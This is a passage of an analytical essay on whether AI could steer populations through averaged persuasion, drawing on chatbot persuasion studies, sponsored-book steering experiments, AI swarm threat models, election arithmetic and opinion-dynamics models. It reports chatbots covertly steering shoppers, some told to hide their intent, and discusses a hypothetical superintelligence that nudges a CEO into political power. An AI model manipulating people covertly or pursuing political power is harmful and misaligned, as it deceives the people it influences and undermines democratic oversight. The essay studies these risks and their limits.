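Participants in all of these experiments were paid. A campaign has to persuade people to start a conversation and stay in it, and those who agree may be unusually interested in politics or open to argument. If one person in 20 takes part and the effect on them is 10 points, the average effect on everyone contacted is half a point. Participants in the 2025 experiments stayed well beyond the required two exchanges, but they had already agreed to a paid study.

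Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns use AI to hold text conversations with voters. These conversations compete for attention with everything else on a voter's phone, whereas people in a paid survey have set time aside.

Knowing that an AI will try to persuade them may not protect people much. Participants in Lin's experiments knew it would, according to Nature Asia (2025), while those in the contest with debaters didn't know whether their partner was human. Both designs produced clear effects, but they differed in too many other ways to show how much knowing matters.

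The chatbot also argued for only one side in each conversation. In a real campaign, the same person might hear from chatbots on both sides, and if these were equally persuasive, their effects could largely cancel out. The experiments are therefore a better guide to campaigns in which only one side has a persuasive chatbot.

### A chatbot that sells books

Shopping may be easier to influence than politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book from a large catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot, and some of the chatbots were instructed to steer them toward sponsored books.

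Salvi and colleagues then asked participants whether the system had favored any products and, if so, which. The detection score is the share of correct answers, averaged across participants, counting those who noticed nothing as zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
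| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, the rate would have been about 20%. Placing sponsored books first had little effect, but active persuasion nearly tripled the rate compared with search. Fewer than one in four people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported noticing any bias. The labels and warning seemed to lower the rate by 5.7 percentage points, but the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points.

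Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, the persuading chatbot's success can't be due to those books suiting shoppers better. But the chatbot could describe a book in terms of what the shopper had asked for, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of generic persuasion from the effect of tailoring within the conversation.

Participants had little at stake. When offered $1 instead of the book, more than 60% took the money, whichever version they had used. About another 5% of people in the persuasion groups gave up their book after learning which books were sponsored. Many people probably had no strong preference among the books, which would make them easier to steer than voters choosing a president.

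In an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 shopping assistant promote one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. About 36% of participants would have switched products if the assistant had promoted the other one. Despite the title, 61% noticed the steering. It still changed their choices, though less than it changed those of participants who didn't notice.

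## How far an AI could steer a population through averages

The persuasion experiments mostly measured the effect of a single conversation. An AI that ran such experiments continuously on millions of people, and acted on the results, might have much more influence. The evidence so far suggests that it could change the outcome of close contests. Any larger effect would depend mainly on whether it could find new methods of influence faster than the public, its rivals and the authorities learned to counter the old ones.

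### The argument for large influence

An AI could test messages, prices or rules on a whole population, as companies do with A/B tests, and keep whatever raised the average response. It wouldn't need a model of any particular person, and small gains could add up, as they did at Airbnb.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect this kind of testing from swarms, groups of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities, coordinate toward a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions. With enough feedback, they write, swarms "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning versions at machine speed. They contrast this with Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which relied on human staff. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The components of AI swarms are emerging,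 but according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could be catastrophic, distinguish between predicting an AI's actions and predicting where they will lead. Their example, in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, is the chess program Stockfish, whose human opponent can't foresee its moves but can be confident that it will win. They expect that the smarter an AI steering the real world is, the harder its actions will be to predict and the more likely it will be to achieve its goals. But chess is a favorable case because the rules never change, the whole board is visible, and a program can practice on millions of games. People change their habits, conceal much of what they think,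 and hold each election only once.

Even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would face limits on forecasting. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a forecaster who starts with an error of 1% knows almost nothing after a week, and measuring ten times more precisely adds only 3.3 days. Averages can still be predictable. Forecasts of a particular day's weather become useless after about ten days, but old records show roughly how warm July will be. Some chaotic systems switch unpredictably between patterns with different averages, so even their averages are unpredictable. A similar problem appeared among people in the Music Lab experiment, where similar audiences given the same songs produced different hits.

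Steering requires less foresight than forecasting. If someone measures the system and corrects it every day, the 1% error grows only to 2% before the next correction. An AI could likewise reverse a trend that it had failed to predict, as long as it kept receiving daily polling data and had enough influence on opinion.

Alex Kastner, who contributes to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines a superintelligence that lifts its company's CEO to political power through coordinated nudges all over the internet. Kastner suspects that an AI only as good at politics as the best humans might also succeed if it knew what everyone involved wanted and could influence them all at once. Kastner expects many of the nudges to be tailored to individuals, so the scenario doesn't rely on averages alone. The CEO also starts out powerful. The scenario illustrates how an AI might steer a population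 but isn't evidence that one could.

### An election example

Suppose an AI reaches 30% of the voters in a two-candidate race and raises its candidate's share among them by 2 percentage points, slightly more than chatbots changed Americans' voting intentions in 2024. If ten million people vote, the AI reaches three million of them and wins over 60,000. Each of these moves a vote from one candidate to the other, so the margin changes by 120,000 votes, or 1.2 percentage points, which is enough to reverse a defeat by 1 point but not by 3.

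If people respond independently, chance would typically change the 60,000 by only about 240. A wrong estimate of the average effect would matter far more, since an effect of 1 point instead of 2 would win over only 30,000 people.

In general,

change in margin = 2 × share of voters reached × shift among them × share of the shift that lasts until election day

| Voters reached | Shift among them (points) | Share that lasts | Change in margin (points) |
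|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 100% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 2 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 30% | 2 | 15% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 2 | 100% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 10 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 2 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 40% | 3.2 |

The 40% and 15% are roughly the shares of chatbots' effects on opinion that remained after one month and after five to ten months. The effects can also fade more slowly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that 57% of a chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks.

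Reaching people may be harder than persuading them. Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign ads once people were exposed to them. They estimated that, with the cost of getting people's attention included, persuading a voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. At those prices, persuading 60,000 voters with a chatbot would cost $2.9 million to $4.4 million, a modest sum for a national campaign. But they concluded that ordinary methods were much easier to scale up, because a campaign can buy more advertising but can't easily get millions of people to talk to a chatbot. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the cost advantage may be larger now.

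An AI would rarely know the margin in advance. Suppose that a race would be a toss-up without the AI's intervention, and that the final margin has a standard deviation of 5 points. Shifting the margin by 1.2 points toward the AI's preferred candidate would then change the winner about 9% of the time. If that candidate were expected to lose by 10 points, the chance would be less than 2%. An AI that intervened in 100 toss-up races would change about nine results on average, although nobody could tell from the vote totals which ones.

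Repeating the campaign shifts the average by less than the sum of the separate effects, because earlier effects fade as new ones arrive. If each month's messages add 2 points and 40% of any existing shift survives to the next month, the total approaches 2/(1 − 0.4), or 3.3 points. If 90% survives, it approaches 20 points. The true limit is unknown, because a tenth message may do much less than the first.

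### AI-edited posts and collective opinion

People influence one another, so a small push could also grow as it spreads. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues studied how this might happen when people use AI to polish their social media posts. They asked nine language models to write or improve posts on contested topics while preserving the original meaning, and scored the texts before and after from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Most edits introduced a consistent bias. One model, Google's Gemma 3, made posts more favorable toward every topic in the main test except atheism.

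In their mathematical model, each person i repeatedly updates an opinion x:

x_i(t + 1) = λ·x_i(0) + (1 − λ)·Σ_j W_ij·f(x_j(t))

Here x_i(0) is the person's original opinion, λ is how stubbornly people stick to their original opinions, and W_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. The function f describes the AI's editing. In its simplest form, f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, which moves each expressed opinion part of the way toward a fixed point ν. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually shifts by the average bias of a single round of edits multiplied by

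(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

Suppose the average opinion is 0.45, slightly against some proposal, and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way toward 0.8. One round of edits then adds 0.035. The final result depends heavily on stubbornness:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Final average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.62 |

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. When 60% of the users used the AI, the final shift in opinions was up to 8.9 times the bias from one round of edits.

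That multiplier comes from a simulation, not from a measurement of people. The model assumes that people average the opinions they see, that adopters always publish the AI's version, and that no news or competing AI pulls opinion the other way. If readers discount polished posts, or writers reject edits that overstate their views, the effect would be smaller.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that a platform can create such a bias with one instruction. They tested the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which the AI model Grok adds context to people's posts, using 78 posts about abortion. Grok's statements supported the author's position an estimated 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. The bias came mainly from a line in the instructions that told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically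 significant. A single instruction can therefore shift the average across many explanations, but the posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, and the test didn't measure whether reading the explanations changed anyone's mind.

### Bots that raise cooperation

An AI might also change behavior by joining a community. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models people who can give a neighbor a benefit b at a smaller cost c to themselves. Everyone is better off if all cooperate, but each person gains by accepting help and giving none. People tend to copy neighbors who do well, so cooperation can die out.

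The researchers scattered bots through the network at random. Some bots rewarded cooperators and gave nothing to people who refused to help. If each person has k neighbors, cooperation becomes the more common choice in the long run once such bots' share of the network exceeds

[(c/b)k − 1] / (k − 1)

If helping costs 2, provides a benefit of 5, and everyone has four neighbors, the threshold is (1.6 − 1)/3, or 20%. Bots that do nothing can also work, because they reduce contact between cooperators and the people who would exploit them, but in this example they would have to make up half the network.

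In the main simulations, adding bots increased cooperation only until they made up 40% to 50% of the network. Beyond that, additional bots separated cooperators from one another and kept cooperation from spreading. A community of ten million people would need roughly seven to ten million bots to reach the peak, a number few communities would accept.

With random placement, nobody has to predict which people will respond, although the rewarding bots do react to what each neighbor does. The formula assumes that success influences whom people copy, but only slightly. No human subjects took part, and people who knew that half their neighbors were bots might behave quite differently.

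### Performative power

Each of these models covers one kind of action. In *Performative Power* (2022), Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner propose a measure of the largest average change that a company could cause with any action available to it:

P = max over f of (1/N)·Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here N is the number of users, z(u) is user u's current behavior, and z_f(u) is what that behavior would be if the company took action f. The function dist measures the difference between the two, and E averages over chance. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a company that publishes traffic forecasts. The company's performative power is how much it could change traffic by changing its forecasts.

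Any experiment on one action gives a minimum value for P, because the company could always take that action. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier estimate that showing an ad in the top position instead of the second adds 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of 21%. We can use this estimate to gauge the company's power over all its users only if the ads one person sees don't affect what others do.

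Performative power is related to the average treatment effect but differs from it. If a change makes half of users watch ten more minutes of video a day and the other half ten fewer, the average treatment effect is zero, but the average size of the change is ten minutes. A company can therefore greatly disturb people's habits without being able to move the total in the direction it wants.

Personalization increases performative power in their theory. Suppose a video site decides which creators to recommend, and each of four creators would lengthen a video by up to five minutes to qualify. The videos are now 8, 11, 14 and 17 minutes long. A rule requiring at least 15 minutes adds four minutes to the 11-minute video and one to the 14-minute video, an average of 1.25 across all four. The creator of the 8-minute video gives up, and the 17-minute video already qualifies. If the site could set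 a separate requirement for each creator, it could get five extra minutes from all four.

This limits steering by averages, even though personalization added only 0.4 points in the British persuasion experiments. Those experiments used personal data to argue better for the same position, but a campaign can also tell different groups different things. In the model from *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025), a challenger can win otherwise unwinnable elections by privately revealing different information to voters with opposite preferences.

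Competition reduces performative power. In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, two companies offering equivalent services have no such power, because any user can switch to the one with easier requirements. Social networks are probably far from this case, since people who leave one lose contact with friends who stay.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

A relationship that holds while people only observe it may fail when someone uses it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy. In the 1970s, central banks set targets for the money supply because it had moved predictably with spending and interest rates, but those relationships then broke down. In *goodharts law* (2018), he grants that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdown, but finds it remarkable that the chosen targets seemed to fail worst.

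At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed as a joke that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He reprinted the remark, which became known as Goodhart's law, in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

Suppose yearly spending has always been four times the bank deposits that the authorities count as money. The authorities reduce those deposits from 100 to 95, expecting spending to fall from 400 to 380. If customers move the other 5 into accounts that the authorities don't count, spending stays at 400 and the old ratio no longer holds.

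The American economist Robert Lucas gave a more general reason in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. People base decisions on what they expect a government to do, so a new policy can change the very behavior that past data describe. One of his examples was the historical tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation was higher. Suppose that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

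If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, unemployment falls from 6% to 5%. If a government then runs 4% inflation every year to keep unemployment at 5%, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays at 4%. The data behind the policy were accurate, but they came from years when people didn't expect high inflation.

The same thing could happen to an AI's methods. A shop that offers a surprise discount to 1% of its customers may see sales rise, but if it offers the discount to everyone every month, customers will learn to wait for it.

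### Whether the AI can keep up by measuring again

The natural reply to Goodhart and Lucas is that an experimenter doesn't have to rely on old data. An AI could keep a random control group, notice within days that a message was losing its effect and switch to another. Central banks couldn't do this, because each had only one economy and no control group.

Measuring again keeps the AI's estimates accurate but doesn't restore a method that has stopped working, so the AI also needs new methods. Suppose a message loses half its effect with every month of use, and one new message in ten works. A team that tests one message a month will find a replacement about every ten months, by which time the old message has lost almost all its effect. An AI that tests 100 a month will find about ten replacements every month.

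An AI would need about 10,000 people per group to detect a 2-percentage-point change in a choice that divides people evenly, so testing 100 messages would take about a million people, plus a control group. If the messages changed the choice by 0.2 points, the same test would take about 100 million.

The effects of real campaigns have been hard to measure, even when the campaigns were expensive. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022) analyzed 819 randomized tests of advertising campaigns that cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. Only 27 tests showed an effect after a correction meant to keep false positives to about a tenth of the positive results. The other ads may have had small effects that their tests couldn't detect. Combining many tests can reveal such effects on average, but it can't reliably identify which ads worked.

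Some outcomes are also slow or hidden. Elections happen every few years and ballots are secret, so an AI could not learn how each test group voted. It would have to rely on proxies such as polls, clicks or what people said in conversation. These could mislead it, as user ratings misled OpenAI about the GPT-4o update, and it could end up increasing clicks without gaining votes.

Prices are a much easier case than voting because a shop records each sale almost immediately. An AI is therefore likely to steer shopping more effectively than voting, even if people are equally open to influence in both.

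### Rival persuaders

An AI trying to steer a population would usually face rivals, and being somewhat more persuasive than a rival would gain it little. If two rivals reach the same 30% of voters, and one persuades 2.5% of them to switch while the other persuades 2%, the margin changes by only 0.3 percentage points. Both sides may still keep spending heavily, because a side that stopped would lose votes to the other.

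Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning AI swarms could simply cancel out malicious ones, because social media often rewards outrage and fear, and ethical groups won't use deception or impersonation. A platform that runs its own AI would also have an advantage over its rivals, because it can change everyone's feed while they can only post messages.

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how a ruling elite would shape public opinion, with and without rivals. The elite needs majority support for one of two policies, but its preferred policy can change with circumstances. Changing opinion takes resources, and large changes take disproportionately more than small ones. An elite without rivals never pushes opinion away from an even split and often moves it closer to one. If 70% of people favor one policy, the elite has to move 20% of the public to reverse course later, but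 if the public is evenly split, it has to move almost no one. A lone persuader would thus have a reason to keep opinion close to 50–50, where small average shifts matter most.

When two opposed elites alternate in power, each may also want to leave opinion so one-sided that the other can't afford to reverse it. Cheaper persuasion could then make the public either more or less divided. These results depend on there being only two policies and a simple majority rule. Real parties also compete at the same time, and voters hear both.

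### Resistance and restrictions

People may also learn to resist. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a friend's objection that there is something like an efficient market for power. Software may stay vulnerable to an attack until someone repairs it, but people notice strange events, adapt and push back. The post replies that human dictators have taken over countries despite such resistance, and that an AI could back many human allies at once, abandon those who made no progress and wait years for a crisis.

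History shows that societies can fail to resist, but it is weak evidence that anyone can reliably make them fail. Successful dictators are famous, but most people with similar ambitions failed, as the post concedes. Backing many allies would improve the odds only if their failures were largely independent, which they would not be if one exposed plot made the public suspicious of all the others.

Labeling an AI may not be enough to make it less persuasive. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that identified itself as an AI or one that claimed to be human, and the two were equally persuasive. But an experiment with single conversations is a poor test of what people would learn from years of manipulation. Schroeder and colleagues see signs that people are growing more skeptical of unverified content and moving to smaller communities. Both trends could reduce an AI's reach,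 though they could also make people distrust honest sources.

Laws and platforms could block the testing. If a platform removes automated accounts, an outside AI can't use them to send messages or measure responses. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination between accounts, which wouldn't require judging whether each post is true. The researchers expect swarms to adapt by imitating real grassroots movements, so the realistic aim is to make manipulation more expensive.

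A platform that does the steering itself is harder to restrain. The European Union's AI Act treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that this wouldn't cover a tool meant for polishing posts, even if it biased them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate, but it is unclear whether courts would count such a bias as one of those risks. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues write in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that checks on single AI outputs can miss the problem, because each output may be harmless and comply with every rule while millions of them together distort public debate.

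### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept that average behavior responds to deliberate changes, and that causing a response doesn't require predicting individuals. They disagree about how quickly the response fades. If people adapt to any new kind of persuasion within weeks, an AI has to keep finding new kinds just to maintain its influence, but its gains can accumulate if adaptation takes years.

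They also disagree about how much better than people an AI could become at persuasion. In a comment on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one reader suggests that evolution has optimized human minds far more for persuasion than for mathematics, which would leave less room for improvement. The reader also thinks persuasion is slower to learn because feedback takes longer. Others point to how persuasive chatbots already are. The experiments can't settle this, because beating today's human persuaders in a short conversation doesn't show how much further an AI could improve.

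A third disagreement is about who would control the AI. Those who expect large influence often imagine one system with far more reach than anyone else. Skeptics tend to imagine many competing systems, along with platforms and governments that could shut them out. The same persuasive ability would have very different effects in the two cases.

Steering can mean changing the winner in a few close elections or raising a shop's sales by a few percent, which takes only small average effects like those that experiments have already measured. It can also mean leading a population to a conclusion that most people now reject, which would take large effects that last and build on one another. No experiment described here has shown such effects. A year-long trial that sent volunteers repeated messages from competing AIs, and sent a control group none, could at least measure how quickly people stop responding.
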